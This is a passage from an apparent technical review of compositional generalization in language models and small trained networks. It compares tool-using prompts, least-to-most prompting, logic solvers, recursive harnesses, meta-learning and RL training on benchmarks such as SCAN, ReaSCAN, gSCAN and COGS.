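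This limits what we can conclude from the success of small trained networks. GroCoT could find a red square because colour and shape contribute to the match separately. When the parts interfere, a large gap remains even after training on millions of examples. Qi and colleagues argue that most earlier benchmarks avoid this problem, and they count Compositional-ARC among the tasks whose input already gives the actions and their order. That seems a little harsh, because a model must first infer the rules from examples, and turning and growing do interfere with each other.

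The seven networks range from 0.96 to 88 million parameters, and the study did not test any prompted language models. It therefore shows that scale helps trained networks handle interacting moves, but not how a model like GPT-6.2 would perform on the same boards.

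## Does the gap close when code, a solver or a harness does the combining?

The gap closes on benchmark scores. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 a set of small Python functions to call, and its ReaSCAN average rose to 97.9%, compared with 82.2% for GroCoT. In 2022, another team raised the same model's score on SCAN from about 16% to 99.7% by having it solve each command in pieces. GPT-3 paired with a logic solver got every gSCAN case right. None of these methods changed the model's weights, but in each case people supplied part of the solution, and that part is a clue to what the model lacked.

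### Functions for the small steps

Zhang and colleagues' human-guided tool manipulation (HTM) uses two models. One of them, GPT-4, first split a few training questions into sub-questions, and a person checked that these made sense and wrote down the answers. GPT-4 then proposed one function for each kind of sub-question and wrote its code from three solved examples. It had to rewrite the code until the function worked on those three, then test it on five more. If the function got one of the five wrong, a person explained the mistake and GPT-4 tried again.

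In the test, code-davinci-002 received a prompt that described the functions and showed a few solved questions with human-written code that called those functions. The model then wrote similar code for each new command.

One of the functions, FilterRelationship, takes a list of head objects, a condition and a list of tail objects. It returns the head objects that meet the condition. Zhang and colleagues don't print its code, but a minimal version could look like this:

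```python
def FilterRelationship(head_objects, condition, tail_objects):
    if condition == "same row":
        return [h for h in head_objects
                if any(h.row == t.row for t in tail_objects)]
    if condition == "same column":
        return [h for h in head_objects
                if any(h.column == t.column for t in tail_objects)]
    # ... and so on for the other relations
```

Take the nested command from the discussion of C2, "the red square that is in the same row as the blue cylinder that ...". In the small grid used there, the red squares are in row 2, column 1 and row 3, column 4. The blue cylinders are in row 2, column 4 and row 3, column 6, and the green circle is in row 5, column 4. With a second, made-up function that finds objects by colour and shape, the program is short:

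```python
squares   = FindObjects("red", "square")
cylinders = FindObjects("blue", "cylinder")
circles   = FindObjects("green", "circle")

step1  = FilterRelationship(cylinders, "same column", circles)
answer = FilterRelationship(squares, "same row", step1)
```

The first call to FilterRelationship keeps only the cylinder in row 2, and the second keeps the square in row 2, which is the right answer. A model that thinks both clauses describe the square would write this instead:

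```python
step1  = FilterRelationship(squares, "same row", cylinders)
answer = FilterRelationship(step1, "same column", circles)
```

This returns the square in row 3. FilterRelationship works correctly in both programs, but it can't prevent the model from misreading the sentence. The model still fills in the arguments, and those depend on which noun it takes each clause to describe.

### What the functions fixed

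The table gives HTM scores in per cent and the change from program-of-thought (PoT) prompting, in which code-davinci-002 had to write all the code itself.

| Split | HTM | Change from PoT |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "yellow square" | 98.6 | +2.4 |
| A2, red squares as targets | 97.6 | +3.8 |
| A3, "small" with cylinders | 98.6 | +2.4 |
| B1, small red circle with big blue square | 99.4 | +21.6 |
| B2, "same size as" with "inside of" | 100 | +34.6 |
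| C1, three relative clauses | 95.4 | +15.8 |
| C2, a clause inside a clause | 95.8 | +91.0 |
| **ReaSCAN average** | 97.9 | +24.5 |
| S5, targets north of the other object | 99.0 | +37.2 |
| **GSRR average** | 99.1 | +13.8 |

The gains on B2 and S5 support the guess that PoT failed on those tasks because its programs defined a relation wrongly. A function has to define "inside of" or "north of" correctly only once, and a person had checked the definition. The same is true of "small", which one PoT program had treated as a fixed size.

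HTM's score also barely fell when random letters replaced the ordinary words. It scored 98.2% on P3, the commands with two clauses, where PoT had dropped to 81.2%. The model still had to match the strings to the grid, so PoT's loss on P3 probably came from having to write longer programs.

Some of the improvement may be due to GPT-4, a stronger model than code-davinci-002. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4 does when it writes whole PoT programs by itself. But all five attempts to automatically generate one function for the whole question had failed. They don't specify which model wrote those functions, but if it was GPT-4, using a stronger model wasn't enough on its own.

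### How much of the C2 result is the human's reading?

The solved examples also included handwritten comments that spelled out the grammar. According to one comment, the small red square has a clause led by "that is", and the objects of step 2 come after the "that is". This nearly tells the model the rule that C2 tests, because the same rule attaches a second "that is" to the second noun.

Without the comments, the C2 score fell from 95.8% to 83.0%. Adding them removed about three quarters of the errors the model made without them, but most of the gain over PoT's 4.8% did not depend on them.

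The functions may not account for all of the other 78 points, because the prompt without comments still contained human decisions about structure. People wrote the calls in the examples, and each call shows which list of objects goes in which position. The function also requires a head and a tail for every relation, so the model has to choose which objects go in each. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether any of their examples contained a nested clause. If one did, the model may have copied its pattern. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test PoT with the comments but without the functions, which would show what the grammar hints achieve alone.

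The ablation also weakens the paper's claim that PoT failed on C2 because it reasons in a single generation. The model apparently wrote its HTM program in a single generation too, and got 83.0% right with no grammar hints. The HTM program is much shorter, so length may matter, but a model can handle a nested clause in a single generation.

In a second test, by Kamali and colleagues, Llama-3.1 70B translates the command into a logical expression, such as "the x for which blue(x) and square(x)". The system scored 95.9% on C2 and averaged 97.5% over the seven splits. Its prompt includes a grammatical analysis, which does the same job as Zhang and colleagues' comments. The analysis made little difference in an earlier version of the system, raising C2 from 91.5% to 92.9% and leaving C1 at 92.2%.

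So Llama-3.1 could read nested clauses with little help. It was chosen partly because it performs about as well as GPT-3.5, the generation code-davinci-002 belongs to. Its prompt included instructions for writing the expressions and general examples that may have shown nesting, so this isn't a clean test of an unseen structure either.

Their system also shows that software can combine parts badly. A trained network with 14.2 million parameters scores how well each object fits "red" or "square", and a fixed program combines the scores. The earlier version took the lowest raw score, but the scores for different words were on different scales, so one word could outweigh another. Scaling all scores to between 0 and 1 and multiplying them, along with related changes, raised accuracy on red squares (A2) from 80.3% to 91.7%.

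### Solving a command in pieces

SCAN, the older benchmark without a grid, allows a cleaner comparison. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used two prompts. The first has 8 examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. The second has 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. The model solves the shortest piece first, and a program adds each answer to the prompt before asking for the next piece. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the steps are:

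```
look right                 ->  "TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK"
look around right          ->  ("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4
look around right thrice   ->  ("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3
walk twice                 ->  "WALK" * 2
whole command              ->  the last two answers joined
```

The multiplication signs keep the answers short, and a script expands them afterwards. The model could also expand them itself with 99.7% accuracy, so the expansion isn't the hard part.

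The test commands require longer action sequences than any in the training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three OpenAI models.

| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt contained the same 14 translation examples with the same written reasoning, so code-davinci-002 had the meaning of every word and still failed five times in six. It was not given the list of pieces or the chance to solve them one at a time. This is the clearest evidence that the model could know all the parts and be unable to assemble them in one answer. Breaking up the command improved the other two models a lot, but they remained well short of perfect, so it helps only as far as the model can handle the pieces.

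Of code-davinci-002's 13 remaining mistakes, six involved "twice" or "thrice" after "around", such as repeating a movement 9 times instead of 12 (4 times 3). In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order. These seven were misreadings of structure, as on C2, but they were rare. Almost none of the remaining errors came from not knowing a word.

Errors also accumulate when the model solves a task in pieces. In another experiment, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. Accuracy fell from 94.0% for 4 words to 74.0% for 12 with least-to-most prompting, and from 84.2% to 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. Most mistakes were letters dropped or added when the model joined its partial answers.

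SCAN is an easy test for this method because its commands follow 20 grammar rules, so 14 examples can cover the whole language. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) explains why the method doesn't carry over directly to richer sentences. They are harder to break up, their vocabulary doesn't fit in one prompt, and the translation of a phrase can depend on its context. In CFQ, where the task is to turn questions into database queries, "a art director" is translated one way when the question is whether someone art-directed a film and another way when the phrase refers to an unknown person.

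They solved this by having the model parse the sentence first, using a series of prompts that each do one small task, such as finding the noun phrases. COGS sentences can have up to 12 nested "that" clauses, so one prompt removes the outermost clause, and they repeat it until none is left. A program then picks examples that match the parts of the sentence, and the model translates increasingly long pieces of it.

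Drozdov and colleagues' method, which had the model parse one layer of a sentence per call, scored 95% on CFQ and 99.2% on COGS. An and colleagues, using well-chosen examples but a single prompt per sentence, scored only 26.0% on the deeper-nesting cases of their adapted COGS. The two versions of the benchmark differ, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Drozdov and colleagues didn't score the parses separately, though the final scores could not have been so high if many parses were wrong. The model could evidently work out nested structure one layer at a time. People still designed the sequence of prompts, and for COGS they hand-picked 89 examples to cover the different kinds of verb.

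### GPT-3 as translator for a logic solver

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning from Text*, moved nearly all of the reasoning out of the model. They used GPT-3 only to turn sentences into simple facts. A solver then looked for an answer consistent with these facts and a set of rules. For gSCAN, the prompt contained seven commands with their translations, such as:

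```
pull a yellow small circle
-> query(pull). queryDesc(yellow). queryDesc(small). queryDesc(circle).
```

A Python script turned the grid into facts. With text-davinci-002 as the translator, the system got 100% on the first 1,000 cases of each of the eight splits. On three of these splits, GroCoT scored 0% (targets to the south-west), 0% ("cautiously") and 22.9% (pulling while spinning). Text-curie-001, a smaller model, made 17 errors, all on the random split. In 11 it wrote an adverb in the wrong format, and in the other 6 it left out the last word of the command.

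The people who wrote the rules had solved most of the benchmark beforehand. Their rules cover:

- how to find the target, including that "small" means the smallest object that fits the rest of the description
- what walking, turning, pushing and pulling do, and that objects of size 3 or 4 need two pushes
- that the agent walks horizontally first and then vertically
- which movements "cautiously", "hesitantly", "while spinning" and "while zigzagging" require

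The third rule makes the south-west easy. It looks like this in the solver's language, where a line that starts with `:-` describes something that must not happen:

```
:- not while(zigzagging), move(horizontally,T1), move(vertically,T2), T1>T2.
```

Unless the command includes "zigzagging", no horizontal move may come after a vertical one. The rule doesn't mention any particular direction, so the solver handles a south-west target the same way as any other, by searching for the earliest way to reach it that obeys all the rules.

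The 100% score on "cautiously" shows even less about learning, because a person had written the word's definition and GPT-3 only had to copy the word into a fact, whereas the trained networks had to learn it from one example. The score also shows little about reading sentences, because gSCAN commands have no relative clauses and can be represented as a flat list of properties. The facts in this prompt cannot express which noun a clause belongs to.

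A smaller experiment is more useful for locating the failure. A robot had to rearrange coloured blocks from one state to another in 3 to 10 moves. When text-davinci-003 wrote the plan itself, it failed in all 40 cases. When it instead translated descriptions of the two states into facts for a solver, it made no mistakes, and the solver found a correct plan every time. The model therefore failed at working out the sequence of moves, even though it could read the problem. However, its planning prompt had only two solved examples and no reasoning steps, so it could probably have solved some cases with a better prompt.

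Translation becomes the weak point when the language is more natural. On 400 stories about family relationships, GPT-3's translation caused 21 errors. For example, GPT-3 took a sentence in which Watt and Celestine ask their mother a question to mean that one of them was the other's mother.

### Keeping each call familiar

All of these systems depend on people to decide how to break up the task. A separate team at MIT studied whether a model can learn to do that itself (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*). They worked with harnesses, the programs that determine the input to each model call.

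An ordinary agent harness adds every action and result to one text, which the model rereads at each step. Eventually, that text looks unlike anything in training. In a recursive language model (RLM), the long input stays in a variable outside the prompt. A root model writes code that examines parts of the input and can send pieces to fresh model calls, each with its own short prompt.

Suppose a root model has to count how many of 1,000 questions ask about a place. It can write a loop that gives each call 20 questions to label and then adds up the counts. With 8,000 questions, the loop makes 400 calls instead of 50, but no call gets longer or harder. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab call such a task "locally in-distribution" because, although the task as a whole is new, every call is of a familiar kind, including the one in which the root model writes the loop.

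They call a prompt "familiar" if the model can solve it reliably, and they don't check whether similar prompts occurred in its training data. This makes the idea partly circular, since a system will naturally succeed if all its steps do. To make it less circular, they compared the root model's outputs on long tasks with its successful outputs in training, and found them much more alike in harnesses that keep the input outside the prompt. On one benchmark, accuracy on the labelling calls was also similarly high for short and long inputs.

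In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, trained on short versions of six tasks and was tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and test inputs had 2 to 4 million. When the model worked inside an RLM, its score on the long tasks tracked its score on the short ones. Without a harness, it often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones.

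Harnesses in which the model can write code but not call itself also did well when a program could solve the whole task, but worse when the task required reading and judging each piece of text. Skills also transferred between subjects with the same structure. For example, training on classifying questions helped with identifying spam.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer a theoretical reason why hiding part of the text should help. Write x for everything the model has written so far and Π(x) for the part that belongs to the current subproblem. If the next step depends only on the subproblem, the correct rule f* has the form

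```
f*(x) = g*(Π(x))
```

A recursive model learns g* and sees only Π(x). A CoT model sees all of x and has to learn f*. In theory, it can do so almost as easily. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n training examples, then with probability 1 − δ

```
error ≤ (|f*| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n
```

where |f*| is the length of the correct rule in bits. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the whole text can imitate the recursive one with only a constant factor more parameters, so the bound barely changes. But it applies only to test cases of the same kind as the training cases.

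The shortest rule may be wrong on other cases. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout training, a CoT model can learn to copy that result from the text above. This shortcut fails on longer problems, and a recursive model can't learn it because it never sees that text. In the experiments, CoT models failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while recursive models stayed accurate on much longer ones. These models learned from training examples, so the result explains failures of prompting only by analogy.

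### When the model has to choose the pieces itself

A harness lets a model divide up a task but doesn't make it good at doing so. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also tested their trained models on eight harder benchmarks that didn't share a structure with the training tasks. Training raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the RLM harness from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the untrained model scored without a harness (22.6). For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the harness raised the average from 30.5 to 46.1, and training on short tasks added only 2.4 points.

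To improve results further, Claude Opus 5.5 studied a separate part of each benchmark, proposed a way to divide the task, and built practice problems that called for the same division. People had done this work in the earlier systems, but here a model stronger than Qwen3.8-27B did it. After training on solutions to the practice problems, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 58.5.

A last experiment tested whether the trained model could combine whole solutions. The researchers chained four tasks so that the model had to solve each one to unlock the next. It solved 97.5% of such tasks separately, so if the errors were independent it should have finished about 90% of the chains. It finished 55.2%, because it tried to do everything in one growing context. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the score to 47.2%. Training on examples of such handoffs raised it to 77.5%.

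Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found the same problem without training. Letting DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 call themselves once improved accuracy on complex tasks, but letting those calls make further calls reduced it. Using the harness for simple searches also reduced accuracy. Response times rose steeply, in one case from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

### Who did the composing?

The systems divide the work differently, and the scores mean little without knowing how.

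| System | Who decided how to break up the task | What combined the results |
|---|---|---|
| Functions on ReaSCAN | People and GPT-4 wrote the functions, and code-davinci-002 chose the calls | Python |
| Least-to-most on SCAN | The model, following people's examples | The model, one piece at a time |
| Logic solver on gSCAN | People, through the rules | The solver |
| Recursive harness | The model, after training | Code written by the model |

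The logic solver's perfect score is due to its rules and shows only that GPT-3 could translate short commands. The SCAN result is the best evidence about the model itself, because code-davinci-002 both divided the commands and joined the answers. Its only help beyond the CoT prompt was examples of how to divide and a program that prompted it for the pieces in order. The result with functions on ReaSCAN falls between these two as evidence about the model.

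Together, these results suggest that code-davinci-002 mostly had the parts it needed but went wrong in setting up how to combine them. When it reasoned in words, it also failed at the comparisons, which Python can take over completely. But on C2 the program itself was wrong, so running it in Python could not fix the error.

For SCAN and gSCAN, someone had to know in advance which pieces make up a command, which was easy because people had designed both languages with a small set of rules. In the harness experiments, the model had to find the pieces itself. Instructions in the prompt didn't help, and only changing its weights taught it to divide the work reliably. These results therefore don't show that the model could compose all along and only needed a better prompt.

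## What training makes a model compose from its context?

Networks have learned to combine rules they read from their context, but only after training that made them practise doing so. In the experiments that worked best, the rules changed from one training task to the next, so the network couldn't store them in its weights and had to find them in the examples that came with each question. Practice on separate skills helped much less. Researchers disagree about how well the ability generalizes beyond the puzzles used in training, and the newest tests suggest that it doesn't generalize far.

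### A new grammar in every episode

The method with the clearest results is meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested on a made-up language. Some of its words stand for coloured circles and others for functions that repeat or rearrange the circles. Every training task, called an episode, has its own grammar. Here are two invented episodes, each ending in a question:

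```
Episode 1                      Episode 2
dax      -> RED                fep          -> GREEN
lug      -> BLUE               lug          -> RED
dax fep  -> RED RED RED        wif          -> BLUE
                               fep dax lug  -> RED GREEN RED
lug fep  -> ?                  wif dax fep  -> ?
```

In episode 1, "fep" means "three times", so the answer is BLUE BLUE BLUE. In episode 2, "fep" stands for a colour, and "x dax y" means "y x y", where x and y are colours, so the answer is GREEN BLUE GREEN. A network that memorized the meaning of "fep" in episode 1 would get episode 2 wrong.

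Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes. For each episode, a program draws a new random grammar with four colour words and three functions and uses it to generate up to 14 study examples and 10 queries. The network reads the study examples and one query as a single input, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct output more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can learn a new grammar only from the study examples, which is a form of in-context learning.

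Training also includes a copying task. The network gets each study example as a query, so it has to find the matching example in its input and reproduce the answer.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of language to 25 people, who got 80.7% of the queries right. The most systematic of their trained networks got 82.4% right when the researchers sampled its answers, and 100% when they took its most likely answer. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, partly because the researchers had mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers.

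MLC also helped on SCAN and COGS, where the researchers created episodes by swapping the meanings of words. On SCAN's test of new uses of "jump", an ordinary transformer got under 1% right and the MLC network got 99.78%. But these episodes gave the network no practice with new structures, and it got nothing right on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than those in training, or on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

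*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar effect. After meta-learning, a network did well on combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples.

### MLC on the grid puzzles

The small network that matched Mistral 8B on Compositional-ARC was also trained with MLC. Its dataset had 100,000 episodes, with 82,908 for training and 8,546 each for validation and testing. The test episodes used three-rule combinations that no training query had required. For example, a network might train on moving, turning and flipping an object at once, then be tested on moving, turning and growing one.

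The comparison with the large models used one split of the data, on which the MLC network scored 78.26%. The researchers then trained it again on three other splits, and its average score over all four was 86.73%. They also tested the network without parts of the training or the study examples. The table, from *Compositional–ARC*, gives exact match in per cent.

| Version | Average over four splits | Standard deviation |
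|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.73 | 6.03 |
| No copying task | 69.05 | 9.23 |
| No single-rule examples | 75.27 | 12.95 |
| No two-rule examples | 21.01 | 19.07 |

Without the single-rule examples, the network's performance fell only slightly, by about the size of the spread between splits. This makes sense because each of the three rules also occurs in two of the three pairs. If an object turns and moves in one pair and turns and grows in another, the pairs have turning in common.

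Removing the pairs hurt performance far more. The researchers suggest that going straight from single rules to three at once is too big a step. But the pairs also contain information that the single rules lack, such as whether an object turns before or after it grows. Unless the network had learned a general order from its training episodes, part of the drop reflects this missing information, and the experiment can't separate that from difficulty in composing.

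The copying task is the most surprising item because it requires no composition. It may teach the network to find the relevant example, which it has to do before it can combine anything. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a transformer trained on Lake and Baroni's language. Without the copying task, the transformer's accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%, and it could reproduce only 72% of the study examples in its context.

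The MLC network's remaining errors also differed from those of the language models. Mistral 8B, even after test-time training, mostly applied only two of the three rules. The MLC network rarely left out a rule, and its errors were usually shapes that fit no single rule or pair of rules. It seems to have learned that all the rules apply but sometimes combined them incorrectly.

The comparison with GPT-4o and o3-mini is uneven, because the MLC network was trained on tens of thousands of puzzles of exactly this family and the general-purpose models presumably weren't trained on any. Still, the result shows that a very small network can learn to do from context what those models couldn't.

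### Making practice out of an ordinary dataset

MLC needs a program that can keep generating new grammars, and most real tasks have no such program. Han and Padó (2024) tried an alternative in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*. They shuffled the training examples of an existing benchmark and joined them into long sequences of questions and answers. A transformer trained from scratch on these sequences can use the earlier examples to predict the answers to later ones. Each ordering gives the model a new training sequence, and the method doesn't require knowing the grammar behind the dataset.

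The same examples appear again in other sequences, so the network could still memorize them. To prevent this on SCAN, Han and Padó also shuffled the output labels. If "jump" means J and "run twice" means R R in one sequence, "jump" might mean R and "run twice" might mean J J in the next.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. In each of the three SCAN splits, the training and test sets contain the same words at similar frequencies, but the test set combines them as differently as possible from the training set.

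| Training | SCAN 1 | SCAN 2 | SCAN 3 | COGS | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | 21.8 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| Sequences of examples | 60.4 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 75.7 | 40.8 |
| Sequences with shuffled labels | 71.2 | 74.8 | 38.7 | not tested | not tested |

Presenting the same data as sequences more than doubled scores on SCAN. The gain on GeoQuery was small, probably because that dataset has only a few hundred examples and is easy to memorize. An ordinary transformer of a different design still scored higher on COGS, at 80%.

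Shuffling the labels helped on two SCAN splits and hurt on the third. Its main benefit appeared in another experiment, where Han and Padó put solved examples from the test set into the context. Networks trained with shuffled labels could use these examples to improve on the rest of the test set, while those trained without shuffling showed no clear improvement, especially on the harder splits. Han and Padó conclude that memorizing competes with learning from context, so a network that can rely on memory is less likely to learn to use its examples.

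Training on sequences still helps when a model is already pretrained. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored 42.8% on the first SCAN split after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.7% after training on sequences.

### Demonstrations made for the grid at hand

In a grid world, the right answer depends on the grid as well as the command, so a demonstration from another grid may help little. In gSCAN, a test grid differs on average from the most similar training grid in about 10 of its 36 cells. Spilsbury and colleagues therefore built DemoGen, which generates demonstrations for the test grid itself.

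A small language model generates similar commands by repeatedly hiding about a fifth of the words in the test command and filling the gaps with other words. Given a command to pull a small yellow cylinder while spinning, it might produce commands to push the cylinder while spinning, or to pull it cautiously. The system keeps the 16 variants that seem most typical of the training data. One transformer solves these, and a second uses the solved cases as demonstrations. Shuffling the action codes in the second transformer's training served the same purpose as Han and Padó's shuffled labels.

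DemoGen's score of 80% on split H, which combines "pull" with "while spinning", depends heavily on where the demonstrations come from:

| Demonstrations | Split H (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Random commands on the same grid | 15 |
| Suitable commands on other grids | 0 |
| Retrieved for a similar grid and command | 56 |
| Retrieved for a similar guessed answer | 17 |
| Generated for the grid (DemoGen) | 80 |
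| Chosen with knowledge of the benchmark | 86 |

A suitable command on the wrong grid was worse than no demonstration. Removing every generated demonstration that contained the verb also hurt performance, lowering the score to 21%, and removing those that contained the adverb lowered it to 30%. Removing the ones about the target object lowered it by only 13 points. The network was evidently combining information about "pull" with information about "while spinning", and it needed both.

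Fine-tuning an ordinary transformer on the generated demonstrations left it at 22%. On Compositional-ARC, by contrast, test-time training helped models that could do nothing with the same examples in their prompt. The generated demonstrations worked better in the DemoGen network's context than as training data for another network, perhaps because the DemoGen network had been trained to read demonstrations. Their quality may also matter, since many of them were wrong.

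Generated demonstrations helped on some tests and hurt on others. On ReaSCAN, the score for nested clauses (C2) rose from 19% to 66%, far above GroCoT's 27.3%, but the score for three clauses (C1) fell from 67% to 28%. It isn't clear why the same method helped with one new sentence structure and hurt with another. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the gSCAN commands in more natural English, DemoGen scored 59% on split H, compared with 19% without demonstrations.

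### Single skills or whole tasks

The networks discussed so far were small and mostly trained from scratch. For a language model, the practical question is what training to add after pretraining. The easiest option would be to train each skill separately and hope that the model can combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks with data structures such as lists and search trees.

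A single-skill task requires one operation. Given the list [1, 2, 3], the model has to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, and answer [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task requires several operations in a row, and the model outputs only the final list. After that insertion, the model might have to delete the element at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on one kind of task or the other, with the same number of training steps for each. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates several answers to each question, a program checks the final result, and training makes the correct answers more likely. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems of length up to 30.

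Training on combined tasks improved those tasks and helped the single skills about as much as training on them directly, while training on single skills barely helped on combined tasks. When insertions and deletions alternated, the model trained on single skills did hardly better than the untrained one, and both did worse the more often the operation switched. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

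The gap was largest on a task where the model has to split a list into halves, process each half separately and merge the results. The score of the model trained on single skills fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. But all versions could already do the individual steps almost perfectly, so single-skill training could add little. This part of the experiment mostly confirms that knowing the steps is not enough to combine them.

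One combined problem contains several operations, so the model trained on combined problems also performed many more insertions and deletions in the same number of training steps. This advantage is separate from composition and could explain why the model kept up on single skills. It is less likely to explain why training on single skills failed to transfer to combined problems.

### Why the transfer runs one way

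He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the failure rate. Suppose a combined task takes T steps, and ε is the model's error rate on single-skill practice problems. Then

```
P(failure) ≤ C · ε

C = max over situations c of   Σ_t μ_t(c) / q(c)
```

A situation c is an operation together with its input, such as "delete the 2 from this tree". The probability of meeting c at step t, if all earlier steps were correct, is μ_t(c), and q(c) is the share of practice problems that are c. C is therefore large when combined tasks often lead to situations that are rare among the practice problems.

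If practice matches the combined tasks perfectly, C equals T, its lowest possible value. With ten steps and a 1% error rate in practice, at most 10% of the tasks fail. If one situation occurs three times on average in a ten-step task but makes up only 5% of practice, C is at least 3/0.05 = 60, and the bound allows a 60% failure rate with the same error rate.

The bound gives the worst case and doesn't predict what a model will do, but He and colleagues show that the worst case can occur. Suppose a model inserts the numbers 1 to 10 into an empty list and makes a mistake only when the list already holds nine numbers. If all ten list lengths, from zero to nine, are equally common in practice, the model gets 90% of the practice problems right but fails every combined task. If its errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, it would complete about 35% of the combined tasks.

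Tasks that split and merge require the model to choose which half to work on next. Single-skill training problems have only one step, so they never involve this choice, and even a perfect score on them does not guarantee success on the full task.

In the other direction, the number of steps doesn't matter. The first step of a combined task is itself a single-skill problem. If a mistake there ruins the final result, the model can't make first-step mistakes more often than it fails whole tasks. So a model that does well on combined tasks also does well on single steps, at least for the inputs that combined tasks start with.

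Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, had found a similar asymmetry without pretraining or RL. In one of their tasks, the model jumps from word to word by matching the last two letters of one word to the first two of another, and writes down the neighbour of each word it lands on. A 150-million-parameter LLaMA model learned all the sub-tasks, including the jumping, but then needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as all the sub-tasks took together. Training on the sub-tasks alongside the full task gave no significant benefit. A model that had already learned the full task picked up a sub-task more easily than one starting from scratch.

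He et al. also ran a small trial on tool use, with 300 training examples of single-call requests and 300 of multi-call requests. Training on single-call requests didn't generalize well to multi-call ones, but training on multi-call requests did generalize to single-call ones. However, the calls in a multi-call request needn't depend on each other, as when a user asks for the weather in different cities. The model may simply have learned to answer with one call, which is a different problem from errors that build up over a chain.

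### Rewarding the answer or imitating it

The kind of training signal also matters, but less than the choice of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct answer token by token. One version of RL rewarded only fully correct answers, and the other gave partial credit for the right parts and the right pattern. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

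| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, RL | Llama, RL with partial credit | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, RL | Qwen, RL with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.88 | 18.49 | 23.44 | 18.41 | 22.68 | 21.81 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 | 70.74 | 78.06 | 79.13 | 78.76 |
| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.88 | 82.09 | 83.23 | 83.15 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.36 | 52.48 | 52.07 | 73.65 | 75.27 | 77.90 |
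| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.21 | 45.92 | 46.17 | 28.21 | 32.14 | 33.76 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.10 | 83.08 | 83.90 | 78.72 | 80.50 | 80.78 |

RL scored higher on every test, usually by one to four points. The gain was larger on SCAN with longer outputs, where Llama's score doubled, but it still got more than three quarters of the cases wrong. Code-davinci-002 had solved 99.7% of that kind of split by working through each command in pieces, far more than either kind of training achieved.

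Most of the gain from RL on that split seems to come from making the model more likely to give, on the first try, correct answers it could already produce. When Fu and Liu let each model try ten times and counted a case as solved if any attempt was right, the supervised Llama scored 23.77% and the RL versions 23.81% and 24.39%.

The errors also fit the matching explanation. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the supervised models' errors contained more three-token fragments that were common in the training data, which suggests that the models fell back on familiar pieces when a combination was new. RL reduced this tendency. He and colleagues saw a related difference on data structures. Supervised fine-tuning worked well at the lengths used in training but much worse on longer problems, while RL held up better.

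Fu and Liu's models had to recall the meanings of the words from their weights, with no demonstrations in the prompt. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether RL would teach a model to read new rules from its context, which is the skill MLC trains.

### Has the network learned to compose in general?

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because nothing in their design guarantees that they combine parts systematically. They didn't claim that no network could. Lake and Baroni present MLC as an answer to this challenge, but a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt has disputed this claim in two papers.

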